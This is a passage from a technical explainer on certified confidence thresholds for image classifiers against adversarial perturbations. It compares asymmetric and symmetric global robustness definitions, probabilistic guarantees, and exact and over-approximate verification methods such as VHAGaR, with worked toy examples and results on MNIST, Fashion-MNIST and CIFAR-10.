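# Certified confidence thresholds for image classifiers: how they are obtained and what they guarantee

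## What a certified confidence threshold says

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It also returns a number that users read as its confidence in that label. A certified confidence threshold is a confidence level above which a proof or a statistical guarantee rules out or limits one specific failure, in which a small change to the image changes the label. For example, if a network has a certified threshold of 0.9 for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, no change of that size can alter the label of an image classified with confidence above 0.9.

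The guarantees behind published thresholds differ in two ways. A guarantee may hold for every possible image, or only for nearly all the images a system is likely to receive. It may also concern the image before someone tampered with it, or the image that actually arrives. A threshold's value means little unless the reader knows which guarantee comes with it.

### Scores, confidence and small changes

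An image enters a network as a list of pixel values, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A greyscale image has one value per pixel, a colour image three. The network's last layer returns a score (a logit) for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The logit margin is the gap between that score and the runner-up's:

$$\gamma(x) = z_{\text{top}}(x) - \max_{j \neq \text{top}} z_j(x)$$

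The softmax confidence is the probability that the top class receives once an exponential and a rescaling have made the scores positive and made them sum to one:

$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{top}}(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Take three classes with scores 4, 2 and 1. The margin is 2, and the softmax confidence is 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.84.

With only two classes, the margin and the softmax confidence carry the same information. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that the confidence is then the sigmoid of the score difference $\gamma$, or $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. With more than two classes, the confidence also depends on the scores of the classes below second place. A margin of 2 among ten classes gives a softmax confidence of only 0.45 if the other nine classes tie for second place, but almost 0.88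 if one class is second and the rest score very low. A threshold on the margin therefore has no exact softmax equivalent, and researchers certify both kinds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use the margin, which they call class confidence, while Athavale's group uses softmax.

Interest in such guarantees goes back to a discovery of the early 2010s. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two research groups independently found that changes too small to see can make a classifier err. An image altered this way is usually called an adversarial example. Such images rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can compute one with little computation. Testing a network against known attacks does not guarantee that it is robust, because the tests give no information about untried perturbations. Many defences that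 withstood the attacks of their day later failed against stronger ones.

A guarantee covers a set of changes fixed in advance, called the perturbation set. This is usually a ball, meaning all images within some distance ε of the original. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. On a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both measures. The same ε can therefore allow very different amounts of change, depending on which distance is used. An L2 guarantee of radius r on such images covers arbitrary L∞ changes only up to r/28. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general conversion and warn that certifying one distance when the attacker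 uses another can create unfounded trust. Rotating an image may take it outside both balls.

The benchmarks here are four image datasets. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017) introduced a replacement made from pictures of fashion products in the same format, with ten classes, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so each image contains 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for MNIST. ImageNet is far larger. It became a standard through an annual contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The 2010 version had 1,000 classes, roughly 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing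 co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). At 256 by 256 pixels in colour, an ImageNet picture contains nearly 200,000 numbers. Exact proofs become harder as inputs and networks grow, which is a large part of why there are so many competing methods.

### From one image to every image

The most studied guarantee concerns a single image. A classifier is locally robust at an image x if every image within distance ε of x has the same predicted class:

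$$\forall x' : \; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

A program that checks this is called a verifier. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust case robust, and complete if it settles every case, given enough time. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because the exact problem is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, as Brau and colleagues note. Much current work therefore accepts verifiers that are sound but sometimes return "unknown".

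Verifying that a classifier is locally robust at a thousand test images does not show that it is robust at any other image. Each confirmation covers a small ball around one image, and a new photograph will almost never fall inside any of those balls. The ball around the new photograph may cross a class boundary that none of the earlier balls came near. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen add that the space of images has too many dimensions for a finite set of balls to cover it in practice.

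One could instead run the verifier on each new image, but this is slow. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), which proposed a faster alternative, reported that most methods at the time took minutes or hours on moderately large image networks, or ran out of memory. A confidence threshold requires the slow computation only once. After that, checking a new image means comparing its confidence with the threshold.

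Requiring local robustness at every image would cover unseen images, but only a classifier that gives every image the same label can meet that requirement. Suppose an MNIST network classifies one image as a 3 and another as an 8, and the perturbation set allows changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Blending the 3 into the 8 in ten equal steps changes each pixel by at most 0.1 per step, because pixel values range from 0 to 1. If every allowed change preserved the class, the network would classify both images as a 3, so at least one step must change the class. With enough steps, the same argument works for any perturbation limit ε above zero.

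The flip happens where the path crosses a decision boundary, the surface on which the two highest scores tie, so the margin is zero and the softmax confidence is at most one half. The requirement can be repaired by applying it only to images above a confidence threshold. This excludes the boundary, and a high enough threshold may also exclude every image within ε of it. The repaired property, called confidence-based global robustness, is that no allowed perturbation flips the class of any possible input above the threshold.

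The repair does not always work, because ordinary training does not force confidence to rise slowly on either side of a boundary. If a network goes from predicting 3 with very high confidence to predicting 8 with very high confidence within a distance of ε, the threshold must be so high that few images pass it.

### One confident image or two

Athavale and colleagues stated the definition in 2024 for pairs of inputs. With threshold τ and perturbation size ε, it reads:

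$$\forall x, y : \; \|x - y\| \le \varepsilon \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(y)$$

This is the asymmetric form. Only x has to be confident, and y may have any confidence at all. Two years later an overlapping group, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argued that the condition can be too strict even for networks that seem secure, and proposed a symmetric form that places the confidence requirement on both images:

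$$\forall x, y : \; \|x - y\| \le \varepsilon \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x) > \tau \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(y) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(y)$$

They illustrate the difference with a picture that a network classifies as a dog with 95% confidence and, after a few pixels are changed, as a cat with 60%. At a threshold of 80%, the pair violates the asymmetric form. It does not violate the symmetric form, because a system with that threshold would reject the 60% answer. Any threshold that satisfies the asymmetric form also satisfies the symmetric one, but the reverse is not always true.

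The same paper contains a classifier small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a single number x, which can be perturbed by up to 1.5. Its scores are x for class A and 0 for class B, and it predicts A when x is zero or more and B otherwise. The margin is |x|, so the softmax confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|x|})$.

For the asymmetric threshold, ask which inputs can flip. They are the ones from which a move of at most 1.5 reaches the other side of zero, that is, those between −1.5 and 1.5. The threshold has to exclude them all. Since confidence rises with |x|, the smallest value that does so is the confidence at |x| = 1.5:

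$$\tau_{\text{asym}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} = \frac{1}{1.2231} \approx 0.818$$

Anything lower would admit some input just short of 1.5, and a permitted move could carry that input across zero.

A violation of the symmetric form needs a confident input on each side of zero. If both have a margin above m, they lie more than 2m apart, which puts them out of each other's reach once 2m is at least 1.5. If m is below 0.75, one can pick an input just above m and another just below −m that are still within 1.5 of each other. The smallest workable margin is therefore 0.75:

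$$\tau_{\text{sym}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.75}} = \frac{1}{1.4724} \approx 0.679$$

The unrounded value is 0.67918, so a threshold of 0.679 would be slightly too low. Certified thresholds are therefore best rounded up. Between 0.679 and 0.818, the symmetric form holds but the asymmetric one does not. At τ = 0.75, for instance, the input 1.1 violates the asymmetric form because its confidence is just above 0.75 and the input −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, belongs to class B with confidence 0.60.

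Leino and colleagues had already given a symmetric definition in 2021, with an extra "reject" output in place of a softmax threshold. Under their definition, no two images within ε of each other may receive different labels unless at least one label is "reject". They proved that a network meets this condition if it rejects every image that it cannot certify as locally robust at ε/2. This works because if two accepted images lie within ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it must share the class of each. By the same reasoning, an asymmetric threshold for ε/2 always works as a symmetric threshold for ε, which is why the margin halves.

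The toy classifier also shows why one should not compare thresholds between networks. Multiplying its scores by four changes neither its predictions nor which inputs can flip, but it raises the two thresholds to 0.998 and 0.953. An operator should care about coverage, the share of images whose confidence exceeds the threshold and which the system therefore answers. If the guarantee is the same, a threshold of 0.998 that nine images in ten pass is more useful than a threshold of 0.8 that two in ten pass.

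### The image that arrives

An operator receives an image y, which may have been tampered with, and does not see the original x. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) therefore define the check on the received image. It has to cover every original from which an attacker could have produced y, a set they call the inverse ball. For L∞ and L2 distance, this is the ordinary ball around y, since x is as far from y as y is from x.

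Under an asymmetric threshold, if y's confidence is above the threshold, y serves as the confident image in the definition. The clean image lies within ε of y, so it must have the same class as y, whatever its own confidence.

A symmetric threshold guarantees less than an asymmetric one. If y's confidence is above it, then either the clean image has the same class, or the clean image's confidence was at or below the threshold and the system would have rejected it. In the toy classifier with a symmetric threshold of 0.68, a clean input of −0.5 gets class B with confidence 0.62, so the system rejects it and might refer it to a person. If an attacker adds 1.4, the input becomes 0.9, which gets class A with confidence 0.71, and the system accepts it. This doesn't violate the symmetric guarantee, but the attacker has turned a referral into an automatic answer of the opposite class. At the asymmetric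 threshold of 0.818, the system would have rejected 0.9 as well.

How much this matters depends on what rejection is for. Athavale and colleagues defend the symmetric form by arguing that low-confidence answers go to manual inspection. In their example, the original image is the one confidently classified as a dog. If the original is instead the image classified as a cat with 60% confidence, the attack makes the system accept "dog" for a picture it would otherwise have passed to a human. That seems a real drawback, although the attacked answer never contradicts an answer the system would have given on its own. In exchange, the operator gets a lower threshold and so higher coverage.

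Neither form guarantees that the system keeps answering, so an attacker can still cause refusals. A clean input of 2 has confidence 0.88 and passes both thresholds. Shifting it to 0.5 leaves the class unchanged but lowers the confidence to 0.62, and the system rejects it.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also certify thresholds against perturbations that are not defined by a distance, such as occlusion by a small black square. The guarantee is that if the classifier is confident enough in the original image, the occluded copy keeps the same class. An operator who receives the occluded copy cannot use this guarantee to infer the original's class, because the square could have covered anything.

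### Four kinds of promise

Both forms apply to every possible input, including images of pure noise that no camera would produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because nobody has a formal description of which images are meaningful. Covering every input can make the threshold higher than real photographs require. It also makes the proof hard to find, because the tools for proving it, which use exact optimisation or over-approximate the network, are still limited to small networks. Many researchers therefore settle for a weaker guarantee.

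One option is to keep the threshold and allow a few exceptions. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw a random sample of images and check local robustness at each. If the sample contains no counterexample, they conclude that

$$\Pr\big(\text{a change smaller than } \varepsilon \text{ flips } X \;\big|\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \tau\big) < \eta$$

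where X is a random image from the same source and η is a small share fixed beforehand. Chance enters twice. Up to a share η of the confident images may be fragile, and there is a small probability that the sample was unlucky and the whole statement is false.

A threshold can also bound failures on average. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses unlabelled calibration images to set a margin threshold so that the probability that a future image passes the threshold and still flips is at most a chosen level β. The perturbations are six mild operations, including rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the same type of guarantee for L2 balls. They note that the bound is an average over possible calibration sets, so an operator's own set may do worse, and that it does not hold separately for any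 particular image, class or subpopulation.

The two probabilistic guarantees are easy to confuse. Blohm's group bounds the share of confident images that flip, while Kalita and Singh bound the share of all images that are both accepted and flipped. If β is 5% and only 10% of images pass the threshold, Kalita and Singh's bound would permit half of the accepted answers to flip.

| Promise | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
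|---|---|---|
| Every input | No allowed change flips any possible image above the threshold (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen; Athavale and colleagues) | Images below the threshold |
| This input | No allowed change flips the image at hand (Leino and colleagues) | All other images |
| Most inputs, with high probability | Among confident images from the sampled source, fewer than a chosen share can flip (Blohm and colleagues) | Which images are the exceptions, and a small chance of an unlucky sample |
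| On average | The share of future images that pass and still flip stays within a chosen level (Kalita and Singh; Zargarbashi and colleagues) | Any particular image, class or calibration set |

A guarantee about the image at hand is usually called pointwise, and one about the average over future images is called marginal. A threshold proven to hold for every input gives a pointwise guarantee for each image that passes it. Guarantees about most inputs or about the average, unlike those for every input, also require future images to come from the same source as the sample.

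### A stable answer can still be wrong

None of these guarantees means that the label is correct. If a network misclassifies an image with high confidence, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau and colleagues stress. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class with a value of 0.75 for every image. Every image gets a certificate, but the answers are useless. This is also the only kind of classifier to which the ten-step argument about the 3 and the 8 did not apply.

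Real networks also certify some wrong answers. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated perturbation size. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, on ImageNet. It certified 70.1% of the images at an L2 radius of 0.14, but certified accuracy was 56.1%. About 14% of the images were therefore certified but misclassified, which is one in five of the certified images.

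Kalita and Singh found that a prediction's stability is very weak evidence that it is correct. Among images with similar margins, the size of the shift in scores under a perturbation predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On clean images, their consistency score was worse at detecting errors than plain softmax confidence in every family of models, and on a retinal imaging task many of the wrong predictions were stable. The exceptions were noisy images and images under attack, where the confidence itself is misleading.

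A certificate also doesn't show whether someone has attacked the image. If the attacker in the toy example adds 3 instead of 1.5, the clean input −0.5 becomes 2.5, with confidence 0.92, above both thresholds. The certificate is correct, because every input within 1.5 of 2.5 belongs to class A, but the original input lies outside that range and belongs to class B. Cullen and colleagues conclude from such cases that certificates may offer more security theatre than security. They accept, however, that the class cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified distance. Zargarbashi and colleagues regard a certified prediction as safe to use, but only for a stated limit on the attacker. The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ on how far anyone can rely on the attacker staying within the limit. An engineer can often measure how large the changes from sensor noise or compression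 error get, but an attacker with access to the image file can make a bigger change, and is deterred mainly by the risk that somebody might notice.

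## Computing the smallest safe margin by exact optimization

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use a program called VHAGaR to find a threshold that provably holds for every possible image. Among the inputs whose label can be flipped by a permitted change, VHAGaR searches for the one with the largest confidence margin. No input with a larger margin can be flipped, so this margin is the lowest threshold that works. They call it the minimal globally robust bound.

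The guarantee is asymmetric because the network has to be confident only on the original image. Each bound covers one class and one kind of change, so a ten-class network has ten bounds for brightness changes, ten more for rotation, and so on.

### The most confident input that can flip

For a class c, VHAGaR works with the gap between the score of c and the best of the other scores:

$$\gamma_c(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} z_j(x)$$

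When the network predicts c, this gap is positive and equals the logit margin. The task is to find the smallest δ such that no permitted change flips any input with $\gamma_c(x) \ge \delta$. Standard solvers cannot take the problem in that form, because the condition has to hold for a continuum of inputs. They can, however, find values that satisfy a list of constraints. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore ask for the largest margin at which a flip still exists:

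$$\delta^* = \max_{x,\,x'} \; \gamma_c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in P(x), \;\; \gamma_c(x') \le 0$$

P(x) contains every perturbed copy of x that the perturbation set allows. The two answers differ only by the smallest step in the computer's number format.

Suppose the toy classifier, which scores class A as x and class B as 0, allows input changes of up to 1.5. The solver then maximizes x while keeping x′ at or below zero and within 1.5 of x. The maximum is at x = 1.5 and x′ = 0, which the formula counts as a flip even though the scores are tied, so δ* = 1.5. This margin corresponds to a softmax confidence of 0.818, the asymmetric threshold worked out by hand.

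### Two linked copies of the network

For a real network, VHAGaR writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. The program contains two copies of the network, one processing x and the other x′.

Most of a network's arithmetic is linear and goes into the program unchanged. The exception is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. VHAGaR borrows an encoding that Tjeng and colleagues devised for local robustness. Each ReLU with input $\hat z$ and output z gets a switch a, which is either 0 or 1:

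$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge \hat z, \quad z \le u\,a, \quad z \le \hat z - l\,(1-a)$$

VHAGaR computes l and u, the lower and upper limits on $\hat z$, beforehand, layer by layer. When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal $\hat z$. When a = 0, the first and third force z to be 0, and the second then requires $\hat z$ to be at most 0. If $\hat z$ cannot change sign within its limits, the ReLU does not need the switch a.

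The perturbation set becomes constraints between the two input layers. For an L∞ change of up to ε, every pixel of x′ must lie within ε of the same pixel of x. For occlusion, the pixels inside the occluding square are zero in x′, and all other pixels are the same in x and x′. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. VHAGaR also handles translation, rotation by a fixed angle, and patches, which are arbitrary changes inside a square. Realistic changes such as fog have no formula this short, so verifiers need a learned model of them.

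The last constraints require the score of class c to exceed every other class's score by at least δ in the copy for x, and some target class t to have the highest score in the copy for x′. VHAGaR solves a separate problem for each target and takes the largest answer, so a ten-class dataset requires nine problems per class. A designer who can tolerate a particular confusion, such as a dog classified as a cat, can leave that target out.

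In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of switches. A network with n switches has $2^n$ combinations of settings, and two copies have $2^{2n}$. The local problem is easier because it needs one copy and the input can vary only within a small ball.

### Pruning the search

The two copies often process nearly the same image, and VHAGaR uses this to remove switches. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4 by 4 image whose corner pixel turns black. The first layer has four neurons, and only one of them receives that pixel. The other three receive identical inputs in both copies, so their outputs and switches must also match, and VHAGaR can drop three switches. The remaining neuron gives the corner pixel a positive weight. Blackening the pixel therefore can't raise the neuron's output, so if the neuron is off for the original image, it is also off for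 the changed one.

VHAGaR carries such relations forward from layer to layer. Where simple reasoning doesn't settle which copy of a neuron has the larger value, it may solve a small optimisation problem on the difference between the two values and stop as soon as the sign is clear. Missing a relation slows the computation but does not make the result wrong.

The search also goes faster if the solver starts with a good example of a flip. An ordinary adversarial attack begins with a given image and looks for a change that fools the network. Here there is no given image, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen designed an attack that adjusts the images as well. It starts from up to 10,000 inputs of class c, drawn from the dataset and from random noise and chosen to cover a wide range of margins. It then adjusts each input $x_i$ and its changed copy $x_i'$ together, following the gradient of

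$$\sum_i \gamma_c(x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \lambda_i \, \gamma_c(x_i')$$

The first sum rewards confidence in the original, and the second rewards pushing the copy out of the class. The weights $\lambda_i$ keep the second sum's effect slightly stronger until the copy's predicted class changes. In a small example in the paper, six inputs start with margins of 1 to 6 and all end at 2, which is the exact answer for that network.

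The largest margin among the attack's successful inputs becomes a lower limit for the solver, which can skip every branch that leads only to smaller margins. This is safe because an actual input attains that margin. If more than 95% of the successful inputs have the same setting for a switch, the solver starts from that setting but can change it later.

### Refuted, undecided and certified margins

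Gurobi maintains a lower and an upper bound on δ* while it runs. The lower bound is the margin of the most confident flippable input found so far. The upper bound is a margin that the solver has proved no flippable input can exceed. The interval between the bounds narrows during the run, and a user can stop at any time and still have an interval that contains δ*.

Thresholds below the interval's lower bound are refuted, because an input classified with higher confidence is known to flip. Those at or above the upper bound are certified, and those in between are undecided. An operator should therefore use the upper bound. Stopping the optimization early makes this threshold higher than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

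One experiment in the paper measures how confident an MNIST network must be in the digit 2 before a black 3 by 3 square in the centre of the image can no longer change the classification to 3. The two copies share 775 of the 784 pixels, and the other nine are zero in the second copy. VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds met within the three-hour limit. The same integer program without the pruning and the attack still had a gap of 10.1 between its bounds. The gap was 86.6 for Marabou, an established verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended with a binary search over thresholds.

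Two sampling methods, one searching 70,000 dataset images for flips and the other 70,000 random inputs, each gave a bound about a third of the exact one. An operator who used either bound as a threshold would accept some 2s at margins where the square can still turn an input into a 3. It is less clear how often this would happen with real digits, because the dataset method tested the blackened square on all 70,000 images. The flips it missed come from inputs outside the dataset, which need not look like digits. The exact bound covers only flips from 2 to 3. A 2 with a margin above it might still turn into a 7, and ruling out every change of class requires the largest of the bounds for the nine other digits.

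### Results on three datasets

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested four main MNIST networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, a Fashion-MNIST network with 550, and a CIFAR-10 network with 664. They ran each perturbation on every pair of original and target classes, with a three-hour limit for the solver. Their server had two terabytes of memory and eight GPUs.

The table below shows some of their results. Every bound is a percentage of the largest margin the network can produce on any input, averaged over class pairs. The fifth column gives the margin of the most confident dataset image on the same scale, averaged over classes.

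| Network | Change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Most confident dataset image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons, trained against attacks | L∞, 0.05 | 57 | 58 | 73 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | L∞, 0.05 | 23 | 44 | 30 | 180 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Black square, 3 by 3 | 9 | 9 | 30 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 80 | 81 | 30 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | L∞, 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 42 | 4.9 |
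| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | L∞, 0.05 | 30 | 59 | 46 | 178 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | Black square, 3 by 3 | 7 | 7 | 46 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Black square, 3 by 3 | 9 | 16 | 43 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Patch of up to 9 by 9 | 51 | 62 | 43 | 63 |

A certified threshold is useful only if real images can pass it. On the 550-neuron MNIST network, the average upper bound for L∞ changes of 0.05 is 44%, while the most confident dataset image reaches only about 30%. A system with that threshold would give answers for hardly any images, even though the proof is correct. On Fashion-MNIST, the most confident images fall in the undecided range, so more computing time might lower the threshold enough for them to pass. For the black squares, the threshold is well below the confidence of the most confident images on all three datasets. The CIFAR-10 results cover only black squares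 and patches, so they give no L∞ threshold for colour images.

Over all experiments, the upper bound averaged 0.9 times the margin of the most confident dataset image, or 0.69 times without rotation and translation. Even a threshold at 0.69 times that margin may let few images through, because the margin is that of the single most confident image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not report coverage, the share of images that pass the threshold, which an operator would need to know.

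How long a proof takes depends on more than the number of neurons. For L∞ changes of 0.05, VHAGaR closed the gap on the 2,077-neuron network in five minutes, but a wide gap remained on the 550-neuron network after three hours.

The headline average gap between the bounds is 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These figures appear to be in raw margin units, because VHAGaR's gaps in the main results average about 1.8 when converted to those units, or about 3% of the largest possible margin. Marabou's average upper bounds were all above 100% of the largest possible margin, so using them as thresholds would reject every image. VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster on average, but Marabou hit the time limit in every test on a convolutional network, so how long it would have needed there is unknown.

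Most of VHAGaR's speed comes from the relations between the two copies. The full program was 78.6 times faster than the bare integer program but only 1.7 times faster than a version that kept the relations but left out the attack. With the 3 by 3 square on the 550-neuron MNIST network, both the full program and the version without the attack finished in 0.9 minutes. The bare program ran for three hours and still had bounds of 4% and 24%. The relations help most when a change affects few pixels, because much of the network then computes the same values in both copies. The attack mainly helps the solver find a lower bound early, 6.7 times sooner than without it.

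### Thresholds differ between classes

The required margin varies widely between class pairs, which the averages in the table don't show. With a 5 by 5 black square on the 550-neuron MNIST network, an image of a 5 needs a margin above 2 to guarantee that the square can't turn it into a 4, and a margin above 13 to rule out a 0. The average over all pairs for this change is about 8, so using it as the threshold would give no guarantee for 5s. The safe threshold is the largest upper bound over the nine targets, taken either for each predicted class or once for the whole network. A single threshold for the whole network is simpler, but it needlessly rejects images of the more robust classes.

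The targeted bounds can also help a designer find weaknesses in a network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen divided the image into 4 by 4 squares and computed, for each square, how confident the network must be that an image shows a 0 for its classification to withstand any change inside that square. The network was most vulnerable at the centre, where the digit is, but some changes to the empty background could also change the predicted class.

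### Noise images raise the threshold

VHAGaR's guarantee covers inputs that no camera would produce, and the rotation results suggest that this raises the threshold considerably. Rotating an image by one degree is barely visible, yet on the 550-neuron MNIST network the upper bound on the threshold for this rotation is 74% of the largest possible margin, more than twice the margin of the most confident dataset image. Moving the image by one pixel also gives high bounds.

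Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call these values counterintuitive. A likely explanation is that some inputs change completely under a small movement. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes its own negative when it shifts by one pixel, whereas a handwritten digit, with strokes several pixels wide, changes much less. If inputs like the checkerboard determine the bound, the threshold for real digits could be far lower. Consistent with this, the highest margin at which a one-degree rotation caused a flip among the sampled dataset images was 8% of the maximum. But 8% is not a certified bound for new images, so the only safe threshold the operator gets from the exact method is one that almost no input passes.

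### Margins have no fixed scale

Rescaling the scores changes a margin threshold, just as it changed the toy classifier's softmax thresholds. Multiplying all the weights and biases in a network's last layer by ten makes every margin and every certified threshold ten times larger. In VHAGaR's experiments, the largest possible margin ranges from 2.84 on one MNIST network to 147 on another. A threshold of 5 would reject every input on the first network but would be about 3% of the maximum on the second.

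The table divides by the largest possible margin, which removes the effect of rescaling but does not make networks fully comparable. The maximum may come from an input that looks like noise, and the most confident dataset images reach 29% to 73% of that maximum, depending on the network. As a result, some images reach the certified threshold of 58% on the 100-neuron MNIST network, but none reach the threshold of 44% on the 550-neuron one.

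Comparing the threshold with the margins of real images is more informative. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trained the 100-neuron network both with and without a defence against attacks. For brightness increases of up to 0.1, the upper bound was 22% with the defence and 36% without it. The most confident dataset images had margins of 73% and 45%, respectively. The threshold was therefore 30% of the highest image margin for the defended network and 80% for the undefended one, which suggests that the defence helped considerably. Coverage on new images would be an even better measure.

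### Bounding how far the scores move

Earlier exact work on global robustness bounded the change in a network's scores without asking whether the class changed. Katz and colleagues introduced the encoding with two copies in 2017, in a verifier called Reluplex. The property, as Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, restate it, is that score j moves by at most some amount $\kappa_j$ whenever the input moves by at most ε:

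$$\forall x, x' : \; \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |z_j(x) - z_j(x')| \le \kappa_j$$

Such a bound yields a margin threshold, though a crude one. At worst, the score of the predicted class i falls by $\kappa_i$ while the score of a rival j rises by $\kappa_j$, so a lead of more than $\kappa_i + \kappa_j$ cannot disappear. This threshold can be much higher than necessary, because the largest fall in one score and the largest rise in the other may occur on different inputs, and the classifier may not be confident on either. VHAGaR avoids this problem by tracking all the scores of one input together.

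Wang and colleagues found that even for this simpler property, exact methods quickly became impractical as networks grew. On networks that predict fuel consumption, Reluplex took eight hours with 16 neurons. An integer program took 74 seconds with 32 neurons, but neither method finished within a day with 64. They therefore used an approximate method, which adds variables for the difference between corresponding neurons in the two copies and replaces many of the ReLUs with simpler linear limits that never understate the possible change.

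It took 3.5 hours to bound how far the scores of an MNIST network with 5,824 neurons can move when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For two of the ten scores, the bounds were 1.521 and 1.175, so a lead of more than 2.70 between those two classes is safe. Attacks on dataset images moved the same scores by only 0.519 and 0.407. The true maximums lie between the attack results and the bounds, so the smallest safe lead could be considerably below 2.70.

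### Later work and the limit on network size

The largest network in VHAGaR's experiments has 2,077 neurons, far fewer than in the networks people use for photographs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) states that global verifiers still could not handle networks as large as those local verifiers can. Designers commonly check local robustness on a test set instead, which at least helps them compare networks.

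*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on bounding score changes. When the approximate limits are too loose to settle a problem, its program, SABRE, splits the problem into two cases according to which copy of a neuron has the larger input. On the largest network tested, an MNIST classifier with 9,518 neurons, SABRE and the approximate method it builds on together settled 50 of 156 problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. These problems are much smaller than VHAGaR's. Each covers only images in which no pixel differs from a known image by more than 12/256, so the results cannot supply a threshold for new images.

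Exact thresholds may be easier to compute for networks built from logic gates. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a solver with binary search to find the lowest confidence threshold that guarantees global robustness for such networks. Its experiments use tables of data about people instead of images. On the Adult dataset, when the permitted change was large, no valid input could reach the certified threshold, a difficulty that also arose in VHAGaR's experiments.

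Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, who developed VHAGaR, have since worked on privacy. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) computes a bound that identifies every input whose label might reveal something about an individual training example. Their system adds noise only to the labels of those inputs, which slightly reduces accuracy. For robustness thresholds on softmax confidence, Athavale and colleagues use over-approximation instead of exact optimisation.

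## Proving a softmax threshold by over-approximation

VHAGaR certifies margins, but most systems report a probability. To prove that a threshold of 90% holds for every possible input, a verifier has to model softmax as well as the network, and the usual solvers cannot handle softmax's exponentials. The methods in this section therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot, and search it for a case where a confident input flips. If there is none, the threshold holds for every input in a stated range, which is as strong a guarantee as VHAGaR's. If the search finds one, it may depend on an output the network cannot produce, so the threshold is neither proved nor disproved.

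### A network joined to its own copy

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues joined a network to a copy of itself, much as VHAGaR does, so that one run processes both x and y and an ordinary verifier can check a statement about two inputs. They used Marabou, which is complete for piecewise-linear networks. Marabou searches for a pair within ε of each other in which x has confidence above τ and y has a different class. If it proves that no such pair exists, τ is a valid asymmetric threshold. Marabou cannot express "a different class" directly, so the method runs separate queries for each class that x could have.

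Softmax does not consist of straight-line pieces, so Athavale's group replaced it. The confidence in the top class equals the sigmoid $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ of the top score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. With n classes, this logarithm lies between the runner-up's score and that score plus ln(n − 1). An input with margin γ therefore satisfies

$$\sigma\big(\gamma - \ln(n-1)\big) \;\le\; \text{conf}(x) \;\le\; \sigma(\gamma)$$

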